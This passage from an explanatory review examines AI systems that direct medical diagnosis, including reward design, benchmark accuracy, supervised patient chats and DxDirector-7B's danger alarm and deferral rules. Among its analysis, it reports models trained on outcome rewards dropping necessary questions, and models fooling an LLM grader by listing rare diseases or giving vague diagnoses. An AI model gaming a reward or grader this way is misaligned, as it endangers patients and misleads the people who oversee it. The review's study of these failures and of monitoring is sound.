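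The reward does not depend on whether a correct diagnosis was a lucky guess or was based on good evidence. In the example of the man with anaemia, his history and examination count as one request, his blood tests as a second and the colonoscopy as a third. If the answer key lists bowel cancer, a model that guesses cancer after the blood tests earns 5 points. A model that requests the colonoscopy and learns of the tumour earns 3.3, although only this model has given a surgeon grounds to operate. If the key lists iron-deficiency anaemia, the colonoscopy can only lower the reward, so the model learns to stop without requesting it and nobody looks for the cancer.

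A lucky guess also affects the rest of the case, because the next step starts from the highest-scoring alternative. Guessing probably succeeds more often on exam questions than with patients, because question writers include details that point to one answer.

The same training does discourage shortcuts that usually fail, because a strategy that is wrong most of the time loses most of its comparisons with one that is always right. Reducing requests is also a reasonable goal, because tests take physicians' time and can hurt patients. But the risk worth taking to avoid a test depends on the disease, and the reward doesn't account for this. A 30% chance of missing a cold may be acceptable, but not a 30% chance of missing cancer.

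We don't know whether DxDirector-7B learned such shortcuts. In the main text of both versions of the paper, Xu and colleagues don't report comparing the model before and after the third stage, or with a model rewarded for correctness alone. The finished model is more accurate than other LLMs, but the first two stages could account for that. A useful test would compare these three models on dangerous diseases that resemble harmless ones, and check whether the third stage removed requests that the diagnosis needed.

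### A reward that removed useful questions

Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, ran the experiment closest to that test. They trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical LLM, on computer-generated patients whose hidden condition they knew, so they could calculate the ideal sequence of questions for each. The model could ask for one finding at a time before choosing an action. Its reward was the value of that action minus 0.03 for each question.

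In one task, the model assessed patients with chest or abdominal pain. In another, it learned from worked examples, as DxDirector-7B did, and then decided whether to renew a prescription. The table gives its results on new patients.

| Task and training | Questions per patient | Average score | Score on high-risk patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest or abdominal pain, before training | 2.5 | 0.251 | 0.160 |
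| Chest or abdominal pain, rewarded for outcome | 1.8 | 0.285 | 0.098 |
| Prescriptions, after worked examples | 2.8 | 0.318 | 0.195 |
| Prescriptions, then rewarded for outcome | 1.3 | 0.431 | 0.032 |

In both tasks, training raised the model's average score, but the model asked fewer questions and did worse with high-risk patients. The ideal number of questions for chest or abdominal pain was about 3.9, and the model was asking too few even before training. For one patient with dangerous abdominal pain, the ideal sequence was four questions and then emergency treatment. After training, the model most often asked one question and then admitted the patient to hospital without that treatment.

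The high-risk results are weak evidence on their own, since they come from two of 60 patients in the pain task and seven of 60 in the prescription task. Murphy and Saenz also ran the prescription experiment only once, and their training algorithm accounts for the size of rewards, unlike DPO. The drop in questions is better supported, because it appears in both tasks and on average across three training runs in the pain task. The experiments show that rewarding correct outcomes and penalizing questions can make a model look better on average because it has stopped asking necessary questions, but they don't show how many useful questions DxDirector-7B stopped asking, if any.

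### Rewarding the question as well as the answer

One remedy is to reward each question according to how much its answer reduces uncertainty about the patient's condition. When Murphy and Saenz tried this in the pain task, the average score rose to 0.313, and the score on high-risk patients was 0.157, almost back to its starting level. The most convincing gain was among the 35 patients at moderate risk. The share for whom at least one of 12 attempts came close to the ideal rose from 38% with the outcome reward to 67%. Still, the model asked only 2.1 questions on average.

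Too much credit for gathering information makes the model ask too many questions. In a third task, on the dose of a blood thinner, Murphy and Saenz found that a high reward for information led the model to ask 4.1 questions when about 2.8 were ideal, and its score fell below that of the untrained model. They could calculate the value of each question exactly because they had written the probabilities for their patients themselves, but nobody has such probabilities for real patients.

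When cases are based on real patients, researchers have to judge the questions another way. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a second LLM decide whether the requested examinations could distinguish between the possible diagnoses. If so, the model earned a bonus of 0.1, compared with a maximum of 1 for the diagnosis itself. By this standard, a colonoscopy for the man with anaemia would earn credit even if the model could have guessed the cancer. However, the second LLM can be fooled. Hua and colleagues found models adding rare diseases to every list or giving diagnoses so vague that they matched many diseases, and the researchers introduced a penalty for both.

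Another approach uses the tests in the patient's record as a guide. The agent in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) earns separate rewards for the right diagnosis and for recommending the examinations on record, and loses reward if it runs out of turns. This discourages guessing, but it also teaches the agent to recommend any unnecessary tests that physicians ordered. *MedAction* (2026) also bases the reward on how the model uses each result, so a recorded test earns credit only if the model's leading diagnosis does not then move further from the correct one. This cut the share of tests followed by a move away from the correct diagnosis to 4.6%, from 15.2% with a reward for matching the record.

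DxDirector-7B's reward also doesn't encourage the model to hand over a case it cannot diagnose. Handing over would earn nothing, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess might earn points. The agent in *TrustMed-RL* (2026) can end a case by deferring to a human instead of making a diagnosis. DxDirector-7B relies on the separate risk monitor or the physician to stop a dangerous case.

### What changed between the two versions

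In the published version, unlike the preprint, Xu and colleagues call the model a "collaborative tool" and give physicians the final decision. They also removed the reversal of roles from the title and, in a figure caption, changed "directorship" of diagnosis to "driver".

The reward formula, the 10,178 worked cases, the 23,608 preference samples and the main accuracy figures are the same in both versions, so the model does not appear to have been retrained. The physician's power to take over and make the final decision therefore played no part in the training. The reward has no term for a physician's approval or correction, and it penalizes each request to her. A hospital could add her approval to the end of the process, but the model would choose its questions in the same way.

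The new description also fits the model's task poorly. Xu and colleagues now write that the model relieves physicians of "repetitive and low-risk reasoning tasks", but it still decides which disease to look for next and when to stop looking, and they test it on rare diseases and some of the hardest cases in the medical literature. Deciding whether a man with iron-deficiency anaemia needs a colonoscopy is not low-risk reasoning. The published discussion also keeps the heading "Reverse the physician–AI relationship", under which physicians still "act as assistants who provide input only when necessary".

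## How accurate AI-led diagnosis has been

DxDirector-7B correctly diagnosed 63% of the cases in one collection of real cases, and Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of a collection of very hard ones. Both systems chose their own questions and tests, but they worked from the records of patients whom physicians had already diagnosed. AI has led less of the diagnosis in studies that came closer to real care. When Google's AMIE interviewed real patients at a clinic in Boston, it only took the history and suggested possible diagnoses, and a physician watched every conversation.

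### Cases rebuilt from records

To test an AI director on a finished case, researchers have to hide most of the case from it. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o convert the test cases in much the same way as the training cases, so that DxDirector-7B saw only a vague complaint at the start. GPT-4o then played the physician and answered the model's requests from the hidden facts.

The table shows how often DxDirector-7B was right on three collections of cases, with a general-purpose LLM for comparison.

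| Collection | Cases | DxDirector-7B | General-purpose LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| RareArena (rare diseases) | 22,901 | 36.23% | o3-mini, 32.96% |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* (complex teaching cases) | 344 | 38.4% | GPT-4o, 30.8% |
| ClinicalBench (150 diseases from 17 departments) | 1,500 | 63.46% | DeepSeek-R1, 47.28% |

These are good results for a small model. DxDirector-7B has 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. On ClinicalBench it came first in 14 of the 17 departments, and in neurosurgery it led by 40 percentage points. It did not lead in dermatology, plastic surgery or psychiatry, which Xu and colleagues attribute to physicians in those fields relying heavily on seeing and talking to the patient. It was still wrong in more than a third of the ClinicalBench cases and in over 60% of the other cases.

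DxDirector-7B's lead may come partly from its training on thousands of cases in this format, since the other models got only a prompt explaining the procedure. Its training data may also have included reports on some of the test patients, because RareArena takes its cases from PubMed Central, an archive of medical papers that supplied part of the model's training text. The general-purpose models were probably trained on many of the same reports, so this overlap would tend to raise all the scores.

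Xu and colleagues also write that the model outperforms physicians on the *New England Journal* cases, by 38.4% to 32.5%. The physicians' figure comes from another study, so we can't assume that they saw the same cases or had to ask for each finding. With 344 cases, the model's score has a margin of error of about five points, so the low end of its range is only just above 32.5%, even if the physicians' figure is exact. Xu and colleagues call the general-purpose models "statistically inferior" to physicians on these cases, but GPT-4o was less than two points behind, well within the margin of error.

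### Replacing the specialist in 160 cases

Xu and colleagues claim that DxDirector-7B's diagnoses could replace those of specialists in 60–75% of cases in several departments. They tested it on the records of 160 inpatients from nine departments of a top-grade Chinese hospital. Two GPT-4o agents replayed what the patients and the specialists had done, while DxDirector-7B or another LLM led the diagnosis. Specialists diagnosed the same patients separately. GPT-4o then compared the two diagnoses and decided whether the LLM's could fully replace the specialist's.

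DxDirector-7B's diagnoses were judged able to replace a specialist's in 75% of cardiovascular cases and in 60–66.7% of cases in five other departments, including gastroenterology and infectious diseases. In dermatology and general surgery, the rate was at most 50%.

Specialists supplied the diagnoses for comparison, but an LLM judged whether the model could replace the specialists. Three physicians checked a random 10% of the cases, about 16 per model and fewer than two per department. They ranked the models in nearly the same order as the LLM judges had. This supports the finding that DxDirector-7B did better than its rivals, but not the replacement rates, because a judge that is too lenient with every model can still rank them correctly.

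Each department also had only about 18 cases on average, so ranking departments by approval rate means little. If GPT-4o approved 12 of a department's 16 cases, the rate would be 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 93%.

A diagnosis counts as a replacement if it agrees with the specialist's, so the test can't reveal a mistake that both made. If a specialist had recorded only iron-deficiency anaemia for the man with bowel cancer, a model that also stopped there would have passed. Records also make the director's job easier because they contain the tests that a physician thought worth ordering, and the results are available immediately on request. Xu and colleagues warn that results from inpatients at one leading hospital may not apply to primary care or to hospitals with fewer resources.

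### How newer models do

None of the rivals in these tests is newer than early 2025, so DxDirector-7B's lead is weak evidence of how it compares with the general-purpose models of 2026. Those models have improved a great deal, but a study led by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School found that leading LLMs were very accurate at the final diagnosis and weaker at the differential, the list of possible diseases (HealthDay, *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis*, 2026). This weakness may matter little for an assistant that receives a complete record, but an AI that leads the diagnosis depends on the differential to determine which tests are worth ordering.

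Some step-by-step evaluations also don't require the model to choose which medical tests to order. In *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, a 2026 comparison, each model read the patient's history and named three possible diseases in order of likelihood. The researchers then supplied the results of further tests, and the model gave a final diagnosis. This measures how well a model revises its diagnosis, but not whether it would have ordered those tests.

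### A panel of five doctors, all played by one model

Microsoft's MAI-DxO chooses which tests to order. The study of it, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The AI starts with a short summary of each case and asks questions or orders tests, and another model reveals a finding only when the AI requests it. Each visit and test has an estimated price, so Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* can compare systems by cost as well as accuracy.

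MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one LLM play five doctors, and it works with LLMs from different companies. DoNews' *A Top Journal Vindicates the "AI Doctor"* (2026) explains the roles. The first doctor keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and revises it as findings arrive. The second picks up to three tests per round, preferring those that would distinguish between the listed diseases. The third argues against the leading diagnosis and points out findings that don't fit it. The fourth watches the cost, suggests cheaper tests that would be as informative, and can veto an expensive test that would add little. The fifth checks that the reasoning is consistent and that the panel has named its tests properly.

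One case shows what the panel can add. A patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and loose teeth that had begun to fall out. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and ended with an explanation that combined several factors. MAI-DxO identified that the patient had had a gastric bypass and rarely ate fruit, and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy. According to DoNews, the researchers found other cases in which GPT-5 or the older o3 stuck to its first idea for too long, an error the panel's third doctor is meant to prevent.

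DxDirector-7B's training reward counts every request equally, but MAI-DxO's cost limit lets its panel ask a dozen cheap questions before it orders an expensive scan. *Better than a doctor* (Park, 2026) reports Microsoft's estimate that this reduced the cost of diagnosis to a half or a third of what existing systems spent. However, a test's price doesn't measure its pain or risk, or the harm of leaving it out.

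*Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (Fox News, 2026) reports diagnostic accuracy of 83% for MAI-DxO and 36% for generalist physicians. Park adds that the physicians who scored 36% could use textbooks and search the internet, and that those without references scored 22%, 14 points lower. The physicians were general practitioners and general internists, and each worked alone. In a hospital, specialists or a team would usually take on cases this difficult, but the study tested neither.

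Physicians' scores on *New England Journal* cases vary with how researchers test them, from 16% for the unaided clinicians tested by McDuff and colleagues to 36% here. The cases and scoring also differed, so none of these figures can be taken as physicians' accuracy in general. But MAI-DxO scored more than twice as high as the highest of these figures. A team of specialists might close much of that gap, but it would have to score far higher than any of these physicians did.

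Stronger underlying LLMs account for a large part of the improvement, and the panel adds to it, according to TechCrunch's reading of the data, which Sizov (2026) relays in *Microsoft says its AI outdoes doctors' diagnoses in difficult cases*. Microsoft tried models from several companies and got its best results with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

DxDirector-7B got 38.4% of its *New England Journal* cases right, against MAI-DxO's 83%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the cases differ and MAI-DxO starts with a case summary, which contains more information than a vague complaint. The 45-point gap still suggests that a strong general-purpose model with good instructions can now direct a diagnosis better than a small model trained for the purpose, though DxDirector-7B is still cheap to run.

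Medical journal editors choose cases for what they can teach, and every patient in these 304 cases had a disease that somebody eventually identified. An AI that suggests an unusual disease for everyone would do well on them, but in general practice, where most tired people don't have a rare disease, it would cause needless tests and false alarms. We can't use the 304 cases to measure this problem because none of the patients was healthy.

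Microsoft's second test was closer to ordinary hospital work. Park reports that MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47% on data from emergency admissions in the United States. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) describes the system's gains in emergencies as limited. Begeek probably means gains over the same LLM without the panel, which would be compatible with Park's report. In that case, the LLM alone would also have beaten the physicians.

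### Simulated patients and actors

Researchers also tested MIRA, described in *Nature* in June 2026, on a patient simulated by an AI agent. Kather (2026) includes an analysis of how coherent the simulated patient was. This is worth checking in any study of this kind, because the accuracy of an AI that leads diagnosis is limited by the answers it gets. Simulated patients tend to answer the question they are asked, whereas real patients may forget a medicine, misunderstand the question or mention the important symptom last.

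Simulated consultations with trained actors are a step closer to seeing real patients. Each actor plays a patient from a script with a known correct diagnosis. Google's researchers have used these consultations to compare AMIE with primary care physicians at first visits and, in a June 2026 study, at managing disease over a series of visits. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) summarises AMIE's results as comparable to the physicians' and in some respects better. A version of AMIE that took the history and left all medical advice to a supervising physician also did well.

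These comparisons put physicians at a disadvantage, as Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge. The physicians had to consult by typing, as AMIE always does, although they seldom work that way. They could not examine patients or hear their voices. A physician who is good in person may be slow and terse in a chat window, and the raters would then give her lower scores because of her typing.

### A hundred patients in Boston

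Brodeur and colleagues then tried AMIE with real patients at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults who had booked an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before the visit. This version ran on Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 models without extra medical training. Its instructions divided the consultation into phases, and it kept a private summary of the patient, a differential diagnosis and a list of missing information. It used these to choose each question.

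At the end of the chat, AMIE listed possible diagnoses for the patient and suggested discussing them at the appointment. The clinician who saw the patient received the transcript and a summary. AMIE also wrote a plan for further tests and treatment, but the researchers kept it for comparison and did not show it to the patient or the clinician.

AMIE therefore led the history-taking, and the clinician led everything after it. With the anaemic man, AMIE could have asked about his breathlessness, diet and bowels and included anaemia in its list of possible diagnoses, but it could not have seen his pale eyelids or ordered the blood count and colonoscopy.

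One of seven internists watched each chat live and could interrupt it. The patient shared their screen on a video call, and the supervising physician followed the chat unseen. Supervisors had instructions to stop the chat if they were concerned about immediate harm to the patient or someone else, if the AI was causing the patient significant distress, if they saw potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked. Afterwards, the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any errors. The researchers paused after the first ten patients to review the transcripts, then continued without changing the procedure.

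The supervisors never stopped a chat, but they added something on three occasions. One addition was a question about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE when it placed a past operation in the future. The first two additions concerned the kind of danger that a director has to recognise, but a count of stopped chats leaves them out.

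### Ninety per cent, or fifty-six

Two patients missed their appointments, so the accuracy figures cover the other 98. Eight weeks after the visits, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read the patients' records and decided on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE's list of up to seven diseases included that diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 patients (90%). It was among the first three for 73 patients (75%) and first for 55 (56%).

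For an AI that assists, the 90% figure is more useful, because a physician can work through a list of possible diagnoses. An AI that leads diagnosis has to settle on one, and AMIE would have been right in 56% of cases if it had to decide after the chat. It would normally order tests first, so the 56% figure doesn't predict how well it would do over the whole process, but it does show how much uncertainty remained after the history was taken.

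AMIE may have influenced some of the final diagnoses used to judge its accuracy. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the internists had to rely on the judgement of clinicians, many of whom had read AMIE's list. Clinicians who had read AMIE's material said in 57% of their survey responses that it had definitely or probably changed what they did. AMIE was somewhat more accurate for the 52 patients without a confirming test than for the other 46. Its influence on clinicians could explain the difference, but the difference could also be due to chance, or complaints that need no test may be easier to diagnose.

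Brodeur and colleagues also had physicians rate the differentials and plans from AMIE and the clinicians without knowing the source. The two did not differ significantly in the quality of their differentials or in how appropriate and safe their plans were, but the clinicians' plans were rated significantly more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had examined the patients and could read their records, while AMIE had only the chat. Brodeur and colleagues think this lack of information led AMIE to consider more diseases and propose more work to rule them out. If so, access to the examination findings and records should improve its plans.

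Finding no significant difference among 98 patients doesn't establish that AMIE and the clinicians were equally good. The clinicians also had AMIE's transcript, so the study compared AMIE alone with clinicians who had its help. It had no group of patients who saw a clinician without talking to AMIE first, so it can't show whether AMIE improved diagnosis. Still, AMIE's differential diagnoses, based on text alone, were about as good as those of clinicians who had met the patients. AMIE didn't have the clear lead over physicians that it had in some simulated consultations, perhaps because the physicians in this study could work in their usual way.

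Researchers also tracked the probabilities that AMIE internally assigned to each disease during the chat. Its confidence rose as the chat went on, whether or not its list of diagnoses was right, and did not predict its accuracy. When AMIE was on the right track, it had usually been there from early on, and further questions improved its list, but they didn't help when it was on the wrong track. If AMIE led the process and used its own confidence to decide when to stop asking questions, it would stop too early in the cases where it was on the wrong track.

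### Who was missing, and what zero stops can show

The patients were a selected group. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care. The study excluded pregnant patients, people with more than one complaint and anyone who came about their mental health. Patients had to be known to the clinic, use its online portal, own a laptop or desktop computer and have English as their main language. More than half of the clinic's urgent care visits in this period were by people over 60, but about half of the participants were under 50. Older patients often take many medicines and have several diseases, and the supervisors noticed that older patients' chats took longer.

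Screening did not always work. During their chats, two patients turned out to want to talk about something other than the reason on file, one about a pregnancy and the other about a mental health problem. The researchers removed both from the study. A clinic that restricts an AI to suitable complaints will have the same problem, because it has to classify patients before anyone has taken their history.

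Nobody in the study had to go to an emergency department, so whether AMIE would immediately send a real patient with chest pain to hospital when needed remains untested. A physician also watched the patients and the AI. Patients who know this may be less inclined to argue with the AI or test it with something they read online, both of which can lead an LLM to give worse advice.

Even for patients like these, 100 chats are too few to establish that dangerous ones are rare. If 3% of all such chats would make a supervisor step in, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be about 5% (0.97^100). So a true rate of up to about 3% is compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a clinic with 10,000 such chats a year could have 300 that a physician ought to stop. If the true rate were 1%, a study of this size would see no stops more than a third of the time.

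The researchers also replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 encounters, because AMIE had become too slow. They expected little loss of quality. But each model had only about 50 chats, and seeing no stops in that many is consistent with a true stop rate of nearly 6%.

None of this suggests that AMIE was dangerous. The study's best single estimate is that stops are rare among screened patients, and other supervised chatbots have also needed few interventions. To rule out a stop rate above one in a thousand, a trial would need about 3,000 chats without a stop and would have to include the patients this one left out.

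### AI consultations outside the studies

Companies have already let AI lead conversations with patients, as Brodeur and colleagues describe. Babylon Health offered a symptom checker that questioned patients and told them what to do next without a physician involved. It predated LLMs and calculated probabilities from a model of diseases and symptoms. Evaluations found that its accuracy varied, and the lack of physician oversight raised concerns about misdiagnosis and harm.

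Most later services have kept a clinician involved or available. In one American virtual urgent care service, an AI takes the history and proposes a diagnosis and a plan, and a licensed clinician reviews the transcript before prescribing anything. That AI combines older machine-learning models with fixed rules, so its results are limited evidence about LLMs. At the French health company Alan, a physician has to rate each of the chatbot Mo's replies within 15 minutes. Hippocratic AI's agents talk to patients on their own and can hand over to a nurse, but they don't diagnose. These services show that patients will talk to an AI and that clinicians can supervise it. None of them has had an AI choose the tests and reach the diagnosis, so they offer little evidence on whether it can.

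Microsoft intends to try something closer to it. Begeek reports that researchers will compare MAI-DxO's recommendations with physicians' decisions at Beth Israel Deaconess, where the AMIE study took place. According to Park, the patients will come from the emergency department as well as the wards. They will include urgent cases, which the AMIE study did not, and MAI-DxO will have to recommend tests whose results nobody knows yet.

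## When the physician is called in

In the Boston study, a physician watched every chat with AMIE, so nobody had to decide when to call one. An AI director is supposed to save physicians' time, which it can't do if a physician watches every case. A hospital that uses one therefore needs rules for when the AI calls a physician. The AI may call for three reasons: it needs a clinical operation performed, the patient may be in danger, or the AI is likely to be wrong.

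DxDirector-7B has rules for calling in a physician when a clinical operation is needed or the patient is in danger, but not when its diagnosis is uncertain. For the anaemic man with undiagnosed bowel cancer, it would call a physician to examine him and arrange blood tests. His case is not an emergency, so it would not trigger an alarm. If the model then made the serious mistake of attributing his low iron to his diet, no rule would bring in a physician before it had finished.

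### Calls for an examination or a test

Xu and colleagues write that when DxDirector-7B requests a clinical operation, physicians "only need to follow the instructions" of the model. It makes these requests whether the diagnosis is going well or badly, so they are a weak safeguard. They do bring a physician to the patient, where she may notice something the model hasn't asked about, but the model is rewarded for making fewer requests, which makes such chances rarer. Xu and colleagues also suggest that the model could in future call on specialised AI models to interpret scans and tissue samples, in which case some requests would never reach a physician.

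### How DxDirector-7B detects danger

The danger alarm is based on a written list of high-risk states. Xu and colleagues compiled it from the policies of top-grade Chinese hospitals and had medical specialists review it. Other hospitals can adapt the list to their own policies.

| Part of the list | Examples |
|---|---|
| Unstable vital signs | Very low blood pressure, or a fever with a low count of the white cells that fight infection |
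| Critical test results | High potassium with changes on a heart tracing, or a scan report that suggests bleeding inside the skull |
| Conditions that need fast treatment | Sepsis, stroke, ectopic pregnancy, meningitis |
| Safety, legal and ethical concerns | Suicidal thoughts, signs of child abuse, doubt about whether the patient can consent |
| Steps the AI must not take | Starting a prescription treatment |

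Each entry has a definition with thresholds that software can check, a rating of red (urgent) or green (routine), and a note on whether it requires a physician.

Suppose a woman complains of weak legs, and the physician enters a potassium level of 6.8 millimoles per litre, high enough to threaten her heart. A ranking model compares the entry with the list of rules and picks the ten closest. A supervisor, OpenAI's GPT-4o, receives these rules, the woman's complaint, the facts so far and the current goal of the diagnosis. It also receives DxDirector-7B's reasoning, questions and answers as they appear, and rates the situation green or red at each step.

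The diagnosis continues after a green rating, but after a red one DxDirector-7B must stop, and it may summarise the case but not order or interpret any more tests. The physician receives a card showing the woman's complaint, the latest facts, and the rules and thresholds they matched, with no speculation about the cause. The physician then takes control of the case, and the model does nothing more until the physician acknowledges the handover. A log records the inputs, reasoning headings, matched rules and times for each step, as well as the physician's acknowledgement.

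This design is sensible because a separate model checks for danger, so the alarm doesn't depend on DxDirector-7B recognising it, and a physician can verify a potassium level against a threshold in seconds. But the woman's physician entered that potassium level herself and probably knew what it meant. For single results like this, the alarm matters most when someone less expert enters them, which could become common because Xu and colleagues want the process to require less medical expertise. The alarm helps an experienced physician more when the danger lies in a combination of findings that arrive several steps apart, such as a fever and a low white cell count.

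The supervisor can't react to a symptom that never comes up. Suicidal thoughts are on the list, but if DxDirector-7B doesn't ask about the patient's mood and the patient doesn't mention it, the rating stays green. Training that discourages requests can therefore make missed dangers more likely, as well as wrong diagnoses. The supervisor also receives only ten rules at a time, so it can miss a danger if the ranking model leaves out the right rule. Xu and colleagues don't report in the main text how often the right rule is among the ten.

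### Ten emergencies and 500 altered cases

Xu and colleagues tested the alarm on 500 cases from their collections of rare, complex and ordinary hospital cases. They altered cases to include a danger, for example by adding a threatening scan result or a legal problem. The alarm detected 98.59% of the dangers (its recall), and 92.47% of its alarms were justified (its precision).

Xu and colleagues also tested the alarm on ten real, critically ill emergency patients, and it went off for all ten. An alarm that misses 26% of such patients would still catch ten in a row about 5% of the time (0.74^10), so the result doesn't rule out a miss rate of about a quarter. Critically ill emergency patients are also among the easiest to recognise as being in danger. The researchers conclude from the two tests that the alarm ensures DxDirector-7B's safety "in actual clinical use", but ten patients are far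 too few to establish that.

The 500 altered cases are better evidence, but a danger a researcher has added to a record is probably more obvious than one a patient mentions in passing. Xu and colleagues also don't say whether they counted it as a failure of the alarm when DxDirector-7B never requested the dangerous finding.

### Four false alarms for every true one

The 92% precision was measured in a test designed to include dangerous cases. Precision would be lower in ordinary practice, where a far smaller share of patients is in danger, so a physician there could not assume that almost every alarm is correct.

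Xu and colleagues don't give the share of dangerous cases in the main text. If it was half, or 250 of the 500, the alarm would have caught about 246 of them. For 92.47% of all its alarms to be justified, it must also have raised about 20 false ones among the 250 safe cases, a rate of about 8%. Among 1,000 patients of whom 20 are in danger, an alarm with the same error rates would catch nearly all of the 20 but also raise about 79 false alarms among the 980 safe patients, so only about one alarm in five would be justified.

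The result depends heavily on the assumption, as the table shows.

| Dangerous share of the test cases | Safe cases that raise an alarm | False alarms per 1,000 patients | True alarms per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | 8% | 79 | 20 |
| 80% | 32% | 315 | 20 |

The published precision of 92.47% and recall of 98.59% cannot both come from whole numbers of cases out of 500. Xu and colleagues may have counted steps instead of cases, or averaged the results from the three collections. If they counted steps, the chance of a false alarm would grow with the length of the diagnosis. With an 8% chance at each step, a safe patient whose diagnosis takes six steps would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, provided the steps are independent.

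If the figure of 79 is about right, the false alarms are acceptable. A patient with a false alarm gets a physician in charge of the diagnosis, as in ordinary care, and the hospital loses only the time the AI would have saved. In return, the alarm would miss about one endangered patient for every 3,500 patients. The larger risk is that physicians get used to false alarms and respond more slowly to real ones. A trial would have to measure how fast they respond after some months of use, as well as how often the alarm is right.

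### A wrong diagnosis that looks harmless

The published list covers dangerous situations but has no entry for a diagnosis that is only doubtful. Most wrong diagnoses don't involve collapsing blood pressure. The anaemic man's haemoglobin of 92 is low, but he is well enough to walk in and out of the clinic. If DxDirector-7B decides that he eats too little iron, every step can still be marked green.

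In their discussion, Xu and colleagues give suspected cancer as an example of what makes the system hand over a case, but the list categories described in their methods don't mention it. Such a rule would help the man if DxDirector-7B wrote that his low iron might come from a tumour, but not if it never mentioned one, which is when he most needs a physician.

A hospital could add rules for cases that are known to be easy to misdiagnose. One rule might require a physician's opinion before the AI closes the case of any man over 60 with unexplained iron deficiency. Such rules take little effort to add and don't depend on the model's confidence, but they cover only the mistakes that somebody has anticipated.

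This gap could affect many patients, since DxDirector-7B was wrong in more than a third of the ClinicalBench cases. Xu and colleagues don't report how many of those wrong diagnoses would have set off the alarm. The physician still makes the final decision, but if there is no alarm, she may not consider the diagnosis as a whole until the model has finished it.

### When a call is worth its cost

Computer scientists have studied how a system should choose between its own answer and an expert's, a problem they call learning to defer. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) cites work by Madras and colleagues from 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag from 2020, and gives the condition for asking an expert: the expected reduction in loss has to exceed the expert's fee. For a diagnosis that is either right or wrong, this gives a simple deferral rule, which decides case by case whether the AI or the physician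 should make the decision. The AI calls the physician if

AI's chance of error − physician's chance of error > cost of a call ÷ cost of an error

The harm of an error is easiest to measure in calls. If a hospital considers one wrong diagnosis of a mild illness as bad as ten unnecessary calls, the right-hand side is 1 ÷ 10, or ten percentage points. The AI should then call a physician only if its chance of error is more than ten points higher than hers. The table applies the rule to four patients, with invented numbers.

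| Patient | AI's chance of error | Physician's chance of error | Cost of an error, in calls | Threshold | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sore throat | 15% | 10% | 10 | 10 points | AI |
| Unusual rash | 40% | 15% | 10 | 10 points | Physician |
| Anaemic man | 12% | 10% | 200 | 0.5 points | Physician |
| Possible rare disease | 60% | 65% | 200 | 0.5 points | AI |

The AI is nearly as good as the physician at diagnosing the anaemic man, but under the rule it still calls her, because missing a cancer is so harmful that even a two-point improvement justifies the call. DxDirector-7B's training reward cannot account for how harmful a missed diagnosis would be.

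By contrast, the rule doesn't call the physician for the patient with a possible rare disease. The AI is probably wrong, but the physician is even more likely to be wrong. A rule that called her whenever the AI was unsure would use up her time without helping the patient. A specialist might do much better, so a hospital would have to apply the rule to each kind of physician separately. The mathematics in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* allows for this by including several experts, each with their own fee.

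The rule assumes that the physician's chance of error stays the same when she takes over from an AI. Automation bias could raise it, so an AI that calls her in because it is uncertain should withhold its conclusion until she has written down her own. DxDirector-7B's alarm card, which leaves out speculation, would be a good model.

Calling a physician also causes more delay at some hours than at others. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers human experts with limited capacity, so each new call lengthens the queue for everyone else. In the earlier example, the 20 patients in real danger would already share a physician's attention with 79 false alarms, and calls made because the AI is unsure would add to the load. When the queue is long, a hospital could raise the threshold for calling a physician about a sore throat and let patients in danger go first. The paper's algorithm also assumes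 the AI is less reliable while evidence is scarce, so it calls experts more often at the start and learns from their answers. A hospital with a new AI director would benefit from doing the same, even though the AI would save little time in its first months.

### Splitting cases by the AI's confidence

Pranav Rajpurkar, who presented the experiment with 227 radiologists at the transplant symposium, proposed a simpler approach. According to Ramesh and colleagues' summary of his talk, the AI would read the cases it is confident about and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's answer only when they were unsure. This follows from the experiment, in which the AI reduced errors by ten percentage points when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident. Rajpurkar also pointed to research in which sending only the lowest-confidence cases to people raised accuracy by up to 20%, though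 a typical hospital should expect less.

Unlike the deferral rule, this split ignores how good the physician is and how much harm an error would do. A hospital that used it would leave the anaemic man to the AI as long as the AI was confident that his diet was to blame. The hospital would have to account for the harm of an error in some other way, for example by requiring higher confidence for patients who could have cancer.

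The split is also harder to apply to an AI that directs a diagnosis than to one that reads X-rays. An X-ray classifier receives its image and gives its probabilities once. A director starts with a vague complaint, when its confidence should be low for nearly every patient, and its confidence changes with each answer. If it called a physician as soon as its confidence was low, she would take most histories herself. A better time to check is when the director is about to stop asking questions. In the anaemic man's case, this would be just before it recorded iron deficiency from poor diet as the final diagnosis, while a physician could still order the colonoscopy.

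### Do medical LLMs recognise their own uncertainty?

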